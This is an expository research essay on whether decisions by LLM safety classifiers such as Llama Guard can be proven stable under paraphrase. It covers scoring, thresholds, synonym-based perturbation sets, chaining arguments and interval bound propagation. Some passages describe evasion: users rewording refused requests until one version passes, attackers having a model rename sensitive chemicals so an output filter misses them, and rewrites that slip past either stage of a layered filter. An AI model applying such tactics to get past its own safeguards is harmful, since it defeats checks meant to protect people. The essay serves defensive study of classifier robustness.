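# Can safety classifier decisions be certified stable under meaning-preserving rewrites?

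## What safety classifiers decide and what a certificate would promise

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. Companies that run AI chat systems use one classifier to check what users send to the main language model and another to check what the model writes back. A flag from either can stop the exchange. Papers also call these classifiers guard models or guardrails. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as a long-standing layer of defence for large language models, in addition to any safety training the main model has had.

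A safety classifier's decision can depend on wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports one guard model's safety scores for two possible chatbot refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." scored 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." scored 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier passed the first and flagged the second, although both decline to answer and neither contains anything harmful. A strict reader might object that the second refusal adds the claim that the conversation was unsafe. It is hard to say how much a rewrite may add before it stops being a rewrite. The pair is also a single example and doesn't show how often such flips happen.

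The question is whether anyone can prove, for a given text, that no meaning-preserving rewording changes the classifier's decision. Making this question precise requires an exact definition of the decision, a list of the rewordings that count, and a standard of proof.

### From text to score to decision

Most current safety classifiers are themselves language models. Llama Guard, for example, is a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023 (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023). Its input contains a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the AI. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that apply.

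A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The classifier's score comes from the logits for that first word. Write u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion, which ignores all other tokens:

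harm score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

The result lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gap u − s. A score of 0.5 means that the two logits are equal. The opening example used safety scores, which convert to harm scores of 0.02 and 0.59. The rewording therefore moved the gap from about −3.9 to about +0.4, and the odds of "safe" fell from 49 to 1 to roughly 0.7 to 1. The refusal that passed was not close to the decision threshold before it was reworded.

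Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses a variant in which the model answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates a named policy:

harm score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Here LL is the log likelihood of the answer token. Raising the temperature T flattens the scores, and a positive α pulls every score towards one half. With T = 1 and α = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one. ShieldGemma applies it to each type of harm separately and takes the largest result as the overall score. To prove that a text stays unflagged, one therefore has to show that every rewrite scores below the threshold in every category. A flagged text stays flagged if each rewrite scores above the threshold in at least one category, which can differ between rewrites.

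Some classifiers skip the answer token. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classification head, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers for the text and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. By contrast, *FlexGuard* (2026) has the model write out a numeric risk score, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text, reasons in words, and then gives a verdict. If a system samples that reasoning at random, the same text can get different verdicts on different runs, so one would have to show that verdicts are stable across runs before stability under rewording means anything.

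A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 98% of the decisions it makes with confidence 0.98 are right. The formulas above don't ensure this, so the score should be treated as a probability only with caution. A score far from the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a rewording cannot move the score across it.

The operator can choose the threshold in several ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) calibrated it so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *ReGA* (2025) suggests using the lowest safety score found among known safe examples, which lets all of those examples through but also makes it slightly easier for harmful text to pass. Kezins and colleagues compare a threshold that balances the two error rates with one low enough to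 catch every harmful text in their evaluation set. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which a strict mode counts as unsafe and a loose mode as safe.

Each of these choices affects which decisions a rewording can change. Both refusals would have passed if the cut-off had been 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the classifier would have flagged both at 0.99. In either case the two would get the same decision, even though their scores are as far apart as before. Stability therefore depends on both the classifier and its threshold, and a proof made at one threshold may not hold at another.

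### Input filters, output filters and who does the rewriting

An input filter assesses the user's prompt, while an output filter assesses the model's response, usually with the prompt as context. The two apply different standards. Under ShieldGemma's policy, a prompt violates the rules if it contains harmful content or seeks to elicit it, whereas a response violates them only if it is itself harmful. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the AI's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is not.

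The user chooses the wording that an input filter checks, while the main model chooses the wording that an output filter checks. A user whose harmful request is refused can keep rephrasing it, by hand or with software, and needs only one version to pass. The main model also phrases the same content in different ways, because chat systems usually sample their answers at random, but usually nobody is trying to get those phrasings past the filter.

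A classifier that judges a model's responses needs to see the prompts too, mostly because the user can steer the model. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocuous ones, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Their remedy was a classifier that assesses each response in the context of its prompt. Anyone who wants to prove that such a classifier is stable must state whether only the response may change or the prompt may change too. That choice belongs in the threat model, which specifies what changes an adversary may make and how many. Context also matters in ordinary conversation, where a sentence of agreement can be safe after one prompt and unsafe after another, so a response's stability has to be defined relative to what came before it.

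Some output filters also run while the model is still writing. They classify the text repeatedly as it grows, and a single flag can cut the answer off. A proof about the finished response would not cover these earlier decisions.

### The property and its proof

Let h(x) be the harm score of a text x and t the threshold. The decision d(x) is "flag" if h(x) ≥ t and "pass" otherwise. Let B(x) be the perturbation set of x: an exact, written-down set of changed texts. The decision on x is stable over that set when

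d(x′) = d(x) for every x′ in B(x).

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one text x, and every other text needs its own proof. The guarantee covers only the texts in B(x), so it does not apply to a valid paraphrase that the set leaves out. The value of any certificate therefore depends on how researchers decide what goes into B(x), which is a separate question from the proof.

One could check a small set by running the classifier on every member, but the sets of interest are rarely small. A message of twenty words with four permitted substitutes for each word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion. Proof methods therefore use bounds on the scores. If the classifier flags x, it is enough to find a lower bound L on h(x′) for all x′ in B(x) and check that L ≥ t. If the classifier passes x, it is enough to find an upper bound U and check that U < t.

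Such a bound is sufficient but not necessary for stability, as Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out for their own method in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the lowest score over all rewrites of a flagged text is 0.6. A method that computes L = 0.55 certifies the text, but a cruder method that computes L = 0.3 does not, even though the decision is just as stable. So when a method fails to certify a text, either some rewrite flips the decision or the bound is too loose to show that none does.

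A certification method must be sound, meaning that it never certifies an input whose decision can be changed within the perturbation set. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes deterministic methods, which meet this requirement without exception, from probabilistic ones, which may wrongly certify an unstable input with some small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. A method that certifies nothing is also sound, so it matters how much a sound method certifies.

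The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and the method certifies. Attack accuracy is the share that the classifier still gets right after one particular search for the most damaging rewrites. Worst-case accuracy, the measure one really wants, lies between the two and is the share of inputs on which the classifier is right for every member of the perturbation set.

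If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly and a search finds damaging rewrites for 30 of those 90, its attack accuracy is 60%. If a sound method certifies 45 of the texts, certified accuracy is 45%. Worst-case accuracy is then at least 45%, because those texts have proofs, and at most 60%, because 30 texts have counterexamples and 10 were misclassified from the start. It is unknown whether the remaining 15 have damaging rewrites. A better search can only lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof can only raise the lower one. With a probabilistic method, the lower bound has a small chance of being wrong. Both bounds assume that the search and the proof use the same perturbation set. If the search may also reorder sentences but the proof covers only synonyms, the two numbers no longer bound the same worst-case accuracy.

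Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get past a system's defences, is a form of attack. As Kezins and colleagues explain, it shows that the attacks tried have failed but leaves open whether another would work.

### Stable, right, and usually consistent

A stable decision can still be wrong. A useless classifier that passes every text satisfies the formula for every x and every perturbation set. If a classifier wrongly passes a harmful request, a certificate for that decision proves that every listed rewording also gets through. Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, but the classifier that passes everything still scores 95% on a test set with 95 harmless texts and 5 harmful ones. Evaluations should therefore report certified accuracy separately for harmful and harmless texts.

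A decision can be consistent on average, meaning that it rarely changes across rewrites, without being stable. If one in a million of the 95 trillion versions of the earlier message flips the decision, a tester who draws a thousand versions at random will see no flip about 99.9% of the time. Yet some 95 million versions still flip it, and an adversary needs only one. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) describes a similar pattern in well-trained text classifiers, where damaging substitutions are close to nearly every input but very rare. Average consistency may be good enough for an output filter that faces ordinary variation in phrasing, but not for a classifier facing a user who is searching for a version that flips the decision.

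The two possible errors also differ in their consequences and in who wants them. When the classifier lets harmful text through, the harm can be severe, and the person who reworded the text wanted it to get through. When the classifier blocks harmless text, as with the second refusal in the opening example, usually nobody benefits, and the burden on ordinary users adds up quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of their system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this limited how far it could be deployed.

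For security, then, it would already be useful to guarantee one side, that if the classifier flags a harmful text x, h(x′) ≥ t for every x′ in B(x). Lowering t makes this easier to prove, and at t = 0 it holds trivially because the classifier flags everything, so a one-sided certificate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Layered systems make the guarantee harder to get. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers in some domains to select content for a slower reasoning model to review. If content is blocked only when both stages flag it, a rewrite that evades either stage gets through, so the proof has to cover both.

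Five kinds of evidence help assess whether real classifiers can meet these conditions: arguments about how "same meaning" can be defined, deterministic proofs over word substitutions, statistical certificates based on random sampling, verification of regions inside a classifier's internal representations, and measurements of how often paraphrases change the decisions of deployed classifiers.

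## How the set of meaning-preserving rewrites is defined

The perturbation set B(x) needs a rule that determines whether any given changed text belongs to it. The judgment of competent readers about whether the meaning is the same can't serve as that rule, because readers disagree and nobody can ask them about trillions of texts. Researchers therefore prove results about substitute sets that a short rule defines exactly and that they hope overlap with real rewording.

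The set used to stand in for meaning-preserving rewrites can leave out real rewrites, which the certificate then does not cover. It can also include texts with a different meaning, which makes stability harder and sometimes impossible to prove, because the correct decision for those texts may be different.

### Six kinds of perturbation set

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks on text by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. The table applies six rules of these kinds to the question "How can I quickly open a locked door?". The rules are ordered roughly from narrow to broad, but a broader rule does not always allow every rewrite that a narrower one does.

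| Rule | One member of the set | Finite? | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym table at every position | How can I rapidly unlock a bolted gate? | Yes | Reordering, change of voice, other languages |
| At most k changed words (here k = 1) | How can I rapidly open a locked door? | Yes | The same, and any rewrite with more than k changes |
| Bounded edit distance | How can I quikly open a locked door? | Yes | Most rewording, including all three of the above |
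| Added text | My train leaves soon. How can I quickly open a locked door? | Yes, with a cap on length | Any change to the original words |
| Ball around word embeddings | Vectors close to those of the original words, mostly matching no sentence | No, but bounds can cover it | Reordering, change of voice, other languages |
| Free paraphrase | The door is locked. What's the fastest way to get it open? | No usable list exists | Nothing, in principle |

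Under the first rule, every word can change at once, but each can only be replaced by an entry in its own list, and the positions stay fixed. This rules out changing a sentence from active to passive voice. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat". The second sentence has two more words and reverses the names, so word-for-word substitution can't produce it.

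Limiting the number of changed words makes the set much smaller. The twenty-word message from the previous section, with four substitutes per word, had about 95 trillion versions. With at most two changes it has 3,121, and a computer can run the classifier on all of them. Some researchers keep the limit but drop the table of substitutes, so that any word can replace any other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, two such changes give the twenty-word message about 475 billion versions. Some of these versions also change the meaning. For example, replacing one word can turn the question about the door into "How can I quickly open a locked jar?".

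Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, recommend limiting it for attackers who are willing to misspell words. It suits typos and doubled spaces but is a poor guide to meaning. One insertion turns "a locked door" into "a blocked door". "Pat loves Chris" is 10 edits from "Chris loves Pat", which reverses the meaning, but 15 edits from "Chris is loved by Pat", which preserves it. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text changes, compared edit distance with a language model's judgments of whether the texts in 313 pairs meant the same thing, and found only a weak relationship (rank correlation −0.37).

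One kind of rewrite keeps the original text and adds words before, after or inside it. Adding twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁹⁴ possibilities, far too many to check one by one. People often judge that such additions leave the meaning unchanged. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), a program added distracting material to exam-style questions, and student raters judged between 87% and 94% of them, depending on the dataset, to be equivalent to the originals.

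For a safety classifier, though, a rule that permits any addition makes sense only for flagged texts, because adding a harmful request to a harmless text makes it harmful. A harmful request usually stays harmful when someone puts a harmless sentence in front of it, but there are exceptions. Putting "I've lost my key" in front of the question about the door makes an innocent reading much more likely.

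A ball around a word's embedding contains every vector within some distance of it. Nobody can enumerate these infinitely many vectors, but methods that bound a network's output can cover the whole region in one calculation. The drawback is the embedding gap, the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent.

Users reword text by free paraphrase, which includes reordering, changes of voice and translation into another language. No known rule lists every possible paraphrase. In practice, researchers ask a language model for some paraphrases and filter out the bad ones. They can check every paraphrase on that short list, but the result holds only for the list.

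### Building a synonym table

Most of the deterministic proofs concern synonym tables. Jia and colleagues adapted their table from an attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which searched for word swaps that make a text classifier fail.

The table starts from word vectors. Ordinary word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so opposites such as "good" and "bad" can end up as neighbours. Jia and colleagues therefore used "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For each word w, they took the eight nearest neighbours and discarded any beyond a fixed distance. The remaining words form the neighbour list N(w).

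A neighbour can still be wrong for a particular sentence, so the next step uses a language model, which assigns a probability to any stretch of text. A substitute for a word in text x is allowed only if

log P(window with the substitute) ≥ log P(original window) − 5

where the window reaches six words to either side. With natural logarithms, this lets through swaps that make the window up to about 148 times less probable. The allowed words at position i, including the original word, form the set S(x, i). The perturbation set then contains every text that takes one word from each S(x, i), and its size is the product of the sizes of those sets.

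That product grows quickly. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ versions per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A computer checking a billion versions a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

The original attack had no fixed set of rewrites. It swapped words one at a time and recomputed the neighbours and probabilities from the altered text, so each swap could permit or forbid others. It could also replace the same word repeatedly, which led to what Jia and colleagues call "semantic drift". They instead fixed every list of substitutes in advance from the original text and allowed one swap per position. This makes the choices at different positions independent, which makes a proof much easier.

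In the table, 24,389 of the 50,000 vocabulary words have no neighbours, and neither does any word outside the vocabulary. Jia and colleagues deleted out-of-vocabulary words from the reviews before classifying them, because a model could otherwise look robust by relying on words that the adversary is not allowed to change. A safety classifier should not ignore such words, because they can include new slang for a drug. If a user swapped in slang that was missing from an old table, a certificate based on that table would not cover the rewrite.

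The table also allows swaps that change the meaning. In altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "the worst movie" became "the toughest movie", "badly written" became "desperately written", and "till" became "unless" in a reviewer's remark that they couldn't wait till a film came out on DVD. A search program picked these versions because they fooled a classifier, so they are not typical members of the set, but a certificate has to hold for them too.

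### Why decisions cannot be stable everywhere

It would be convenient to have a classifier whose decision is stable at every text. Suppose that d(x′) = d(x) for every text x and every x′ in B(x). Now take a chain of texts x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each one belongs to the perturbation set of the one before. Then

d(x₀) = d(x₁) = … = d(xₙ).

If x₀ is harmful and xₙ is harmless, a classifier that gives both the same decision is wrong about one of them. A classifier that is right about both must change its decision at some step from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁, so no sound method can certify xᵢ.

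Such chains are easy to find in a synonym table. Jia and colleagues considered making a model robust by giving neighbouring words the same vector, so that swapping them would not change its output. To do this consistently, they had to group each word with its neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours and so on. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A model that treated them all as one word could hardly distinguish praise from condemnation. Pushing antonyms apart lengthens the path between "good" and "bad" but evidently does not break it. The count leaves out the language-model check, which would block some of these steps in real sentences, so it shows that words form chains but only suggests that whole texts do.

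Certificates can therefore hold at many texts, but not at all of them if the perturbation sets link harmful texts to harmless ones in a chain. On every such chain, an accurate classifier leaves at least one text without a certificate, and better training can only change which text that is. Adding a third label, like "controversial" in Qwen3Guard, doesn't help, because the chain then has to cross from "safe" to "controversial" and from "controversial" to "unsafe". The practical effect is unclear, because a chain of a thousand texts needs only one change of decision, and the argument can't be used to estimate how many real messages lie near such a change.

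A one-sided guarantee is easier to reconcile with the chains. If an operator wants only that every harmful text and everything in its perturbation set be flagged, the classifier must flag the harmless neighbour of the last harmful text on a chain. But that neighbour is not itself harmful, so the requirement does not extend to its own perturbation set. The requirement is therefore consistent, and it forces false alarms only on harmless texts within one step of a harmful one. With perturbation sets as large as Jia and colleagues', however, one step can reach texts that differ greatly from the original.

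The argument may apply only to the stand-ins for meaning. If one text means exactly the same as a second, and the second means exactly the same as a third, then the first and third also mean the same, so a chain of perfect paraphrases always keeps its original meaning. If harm depends only on meaning, such a chain can't lead from a harmful text to a harmless one. On this view, the problem arises because the stand-ins require texts to be close in meaning rather than identical. Two words can each be within a fixed distance of a third without being within that distance of each other.

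I think this reply is right about perfect synonymy, but it helps less than it seems to, because nobody can test for perfect synonymy.

 The usable test is whether a competent reader would accept the rewrite, and readers tolerate small shifts. Consider this invented series:

- How do I get my neighbour to move out?
- How do I make my neighbour move out?
- How do I force my neighbour to move out?
- How do I drive my neighbour out by force?

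Many readers would accept each step on its own, yet the first question could come from a landlord seeking legal advice and the last asks about violence. Whether human judgements regularly form chains like this is an empirical question, and drift has so far been measured only in automatic similarity scores. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, noticed that TextFooler, a widely used word-swapping attack, compared each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original. This let the text drift in small steps, which accounted for much of the attack's success. When they made it compare each version with the original, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on reviews.

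### Do people think the swaps keep the meaning?

Alzantot and colleagues reported that people in their study found the texts altered by their attack similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues object to the word "similar", because people may call two long passages similar if only a few words differ, whatever those words are. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28. Texts altered by Alzantot and colleagues' attack, from which Jia and colleagues took their table of word swaps, averaged 2.70. Jia and colleagues rule out repeated swaps, so the 2.70 average doesn't apply directly to their set of rewrites, but it gives some reason to doubt that those rewrites preserve meaning.

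Stricter limits make the rewrites more faithful. Morris and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences, on scales where 1 is the maximum, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to 3.94–4.18 on three sets of reviews, while the attack's success rate on the same sets fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. A narrower table therefore also makes classifiers look much more robust, so two robustness figures are comparable only if they use the same table.

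Hauser and colleagues asked people whether single word swaps preserved meaning, with each swap highlighted in a short stretch of surrounding text. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning survives. The researchers then assumed that each swap in a text preserves meaning independently of the others, so a text with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ, where p is the share of single swaps that are valid. From this they estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they studied did not preserve meaning.

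The same arithmetic is a problem for synonym tables that apply at every position. Even if nine swaps in ten kept the meaning, a review with 30 swaps would keep it only about 4% of the time. Most of the 10³¹ versions of a median review have many swaps, so most of them probably don't preserve its meaning. This estimate makes the crude assumption that swaps are independent, but the error would have to be huge to change the conclusion. This is a good reason to limit the number of changed words, even where a proof doesn't need the limit.

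In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked for the cause in the tables. One attack took its substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by word sense, but ignored which sense the sentence used. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" under "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 swaps by this attack, 20.2% matched the sense in the sentence and 75.4% did not.

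Counter-fitted vectors did worse by this measure. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 27.22 words that were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the word. The test is strict, because a substitute can work in context without being a WordNet synonym, and Jia and colleagues used only eight neighbours. Automatic filters don't fix these lists. Similarity between counter-fitted vectors separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but did little to distinguish the right sense from the wrong one. A common sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into one vector, gave antonym swaps about the same similarity scores as synonym swaps.

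Paraphrases written by language models preserve meaning much more often. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators checked 328 paraphrased instructions of 29 types, and 319 (97.3%) kept the original task. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a language model judge found only five failures in 2,400 altered test questions and agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) had people check about 1,250 question pairs that had already passed an automatic filter, with agreement above 92% on every dataset.

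These figures are good enough for measuring average behaviour, but less adequate for worst-case claims. If 97.3% of paraphrases preserve meaning, a tester who generates 100 should expect about three that change it, and a search for decision changes will tend to pick out those three. These studies also define "same meaning" fairly loosely, usually as the same task or the same answer.

Results also depend on the type of rewrite. Chataigner and colleagues had people rate 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models. For synonym swaps, annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.16 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 33% to 39% of attempts to change the voice were valid. Many rewrites failed for reasons other than a change in meaning. Many synonym swaps sounded unnatural, and in many changes of voice the model didn't follow its instructions,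 for example by adding synonyms. In Tran's catalogue, a language model judged that every tested formatting change preserved meaning, but that only 74% of word-level changes did.

The automatic judges need checking too. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models often accept paraphrases so long or abstract that they read like riddles. Pinneri and Louizos tested their paraphrase filter on a public set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Of the pairs the filter labelled as having the same meaning, 64% were true matches. Keeping only its most confident labels raised this to 92%, but the filter then found just 6.5% of the true matches. It would probably be right more often on sentences written as paraphrases, since more of those are likely to be true matches than the roughly one quarter of pairs in this test.

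### When one word changes the harm

None of these studies asked people whether a rewrite was as harmful as the original, which is what matters for a safety classifier. Small changes in wording can change how harmful a request is. For example, replacing "my" with "a" in "How do I get into my car without a key?" removes the implication that the user owns the car.

Pinneri and Louizos's own examples show how hard it is to decide whether a rewrite preserves meaning. One guard model gave "Don't let anyone in." a safety score of 0.21 and its supposed paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access." a score of 0.90. Pinneri and Louizos treat this as instability, but "unauthorized" adds information that turns a blanket exclusion into ordinary security advice. In another pair, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions." scored 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country."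 scored 0.02. The first sounds like a legal notice and the second like a xenophobic slogan. A classifier might be right to score such sentences differently, though so large a gap is hard to defend for the first pair.

Written rules can settle some of these cases. Under the instructions in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), annotators must reject a paraphrase if it flips a negation, changes a number, swaps subject and object, changes a modality (such as "may" for "must"), or adds or drops anything that alters the claim, but not if it differs only in style. These rules would probably exclude the "unauthorized" pair. They help less with the slogan, where much of the difference is in tone. Morris and colleagues point out that a label can depend on more than meaning. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but changes the right answer if the task is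 to tell modern from early modern English. Labels under a policy against abusive language can also depend on word choice, because a slur and a neutral name can refer to the same group.

Removing risky words from the synonym table would prevent permitted swaps from changing whether a text is harmful, but the certificate would then omit the most important attack, because a user trying to evade the filter would change those words first. For flagged texts, a better option in principle is to define B(x) by harmfulness instead of meaning, so that it could include any changed text that still violates the policy. Chains of rewrites would then never leave the harmful texts, and stability would no longer conflict with accuracy. However, someone would have to decide which texts still violate the policy, which is the judgement the classifier was built to make.

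## Proofs by interval bound propagation over synonym substitutions

A synonym table allows too many texts to check one by one, but interval bound propagation (IBP) can cover all of them in a single calculation. IBP finds a lower and an upper limit for every number that a network computes from the words to the score, and these limits hold for all the allowed texts. If both limits on the score fall on the same side of the threshold, no combination of listed substitutions changes the decision.

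Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used interval bound propagation on image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Jia and colleagues (2019) applied it to text, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

### From substitute words to limits on the score

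A network first turns each word w into a vector φ(w), its embedding. The word at position i may become any word in its list S(x, i), so coordinate j of the vector at that position lies between

lᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, taken over all w in S(x, i).

These limits describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. If three words have the vectors (1, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 5), the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 3 to 5 in the second. It also contains points that match no word, such as (1, 5). These extra points can't make a certificate wrong, but the proof has to hold for them too, so it can fail even when no allowed substitution changes the decision. The twenty-word message with 95 trillion versions needs only twenty boxes, one for each position, because the choice at one position doesn't affect the choices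 at the others.

Each operation in the network has a rule that turns limits on its inputs into limits on its output. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a table of weights. Its rule is simplest in terms of the middle of each interval, m = (l + u)/2, and half its width, r = (u − l)/2:

new m = Wm + b
new r = |W| r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval but widens the result as much as a positive weight of the same magnitude.

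ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, never decreases as its input grows, so one applies it to both ends: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. For a product of two numbers in [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂], the limits are the smallest and the largest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂ and u₁u₂. Softmax turns a list of numbers z₁, …, zₘ into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of item c is largest when z_c is as large as possible and all the others are as small as possible:

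upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(lⱼ)), with the sum over all j ≠ c

The lower limit has the same form with l and u exchanged. Jia and colleagues added the rules for products and softmax because many language models use these operations. Attention, for example, multiplies vectors to compare words and then uses softmax to set each word's weight.

The last step is to compare the harm score with the threshold t. Let g be the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". The harm score reaches t exactly when g ≥ log(t/(1 − t)), so it is enough to compare the limits on g with this value, which is 0 for t = 0.5. Gowal and colleagues build the subtraction into the last linear layer, which gives narrower limits than bounding the two logits separately and then subtracting. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

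### Why the limits can be too wide

Suppose that a tiny network receives two numbers, x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0.5, 1], and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score = h₁ − h₂

and that it flags any score above 0.5. Since x₁ is never smaller than x₂, ReLU changes nothing, and the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. It always lies between 1 and 2, so the network always flags.

IBP puts x₁ + x₂ in [1.5, 3] and x₁ − x₂ in [0, 1.5], which bounds the score between 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. This range extends below 0.5, so IBP can't certify the decision, even though it never changes.

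A score of 0 would require h₁ = 1.5, which happens only when x₁ = 1, and h₂ = 1.5, which happens only when x₁ = 2. The limits on h₁ and h₂ don't reflect that both depend on the same x₁, so the calculation combines two cases that can't occur together.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express this loss as a formula. For two linear layers W₁ and W₂ and input half-widths r, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁| r, whereas IBP returns |W₂||W₁| r. The true calculation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects of the same input can cancel. In the example, the two effects of x₁ cancel and x₂ counts double, so the true half-width is 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. IBP counts both inputs double and gets 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true half-width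 divided by the IBP half-width, which is 1 when IBP is exact and one third here.

### Training that makes the limits narrow

The same score of 2x₂ could come from a network that computes ReLU(x₂) and doubles it. IBP would put that score in [1, 2] and certify the decision. Networks that compute the same score can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to certify, and certified training is used to find the easy ones.

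Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Certified training also uses IBP to compute an upper limit on the loss over all allowed substitutions. It does this by taking the lowest possible logit for the correct label and the highest possible logit for every other label. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the two:

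(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss

The second term penalises wide intervals. Weights whose effects cancel, like those on x₁ in the example, widen the interval without improving the score, so training tends to shrink them. The proof's validity does not depend on how well this works, because IBP is sound for any weights.

Early in training, the intervals are usually too wide for the second term to give much useful guidance. Jia and colleagues therefore start with each box shrunk to the original word's vector and gradually enlarge it. As ε rises from 0 to 1, the lower limit is φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε(φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − lᵢⱼ), and the upper limit changes in the same way. On their development data, using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an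 LSTM, which reads the words in order and keeps a running memory. The LSTM recovered to 62.0% when κ also had its final value from the start, so the gradual schedule is not equally important for every network.

Certified accuracy also depends on the word vectors. Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the standard word vectors and the boxes, so that training could move synonyms into positions that fit a box closely. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before the layer was applied, the CNN's certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%, compared with about 50% for a classifier that gives every review the same label.

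Certified training narrows the limits a great deal. After Gowal and colleagues trained a network this way to recognise handwritten digits, IBP could guarantee an error rate of at most 2.92% under small changes to the pixels. A much slower, more exact method lowered that only to 2.23%. On small colour photographs, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a network trained on attack examples and 0.803 for one trained with IBP, but the IBP network's ordinary accuracy was lower, at 63.0% compared with 81.2%.

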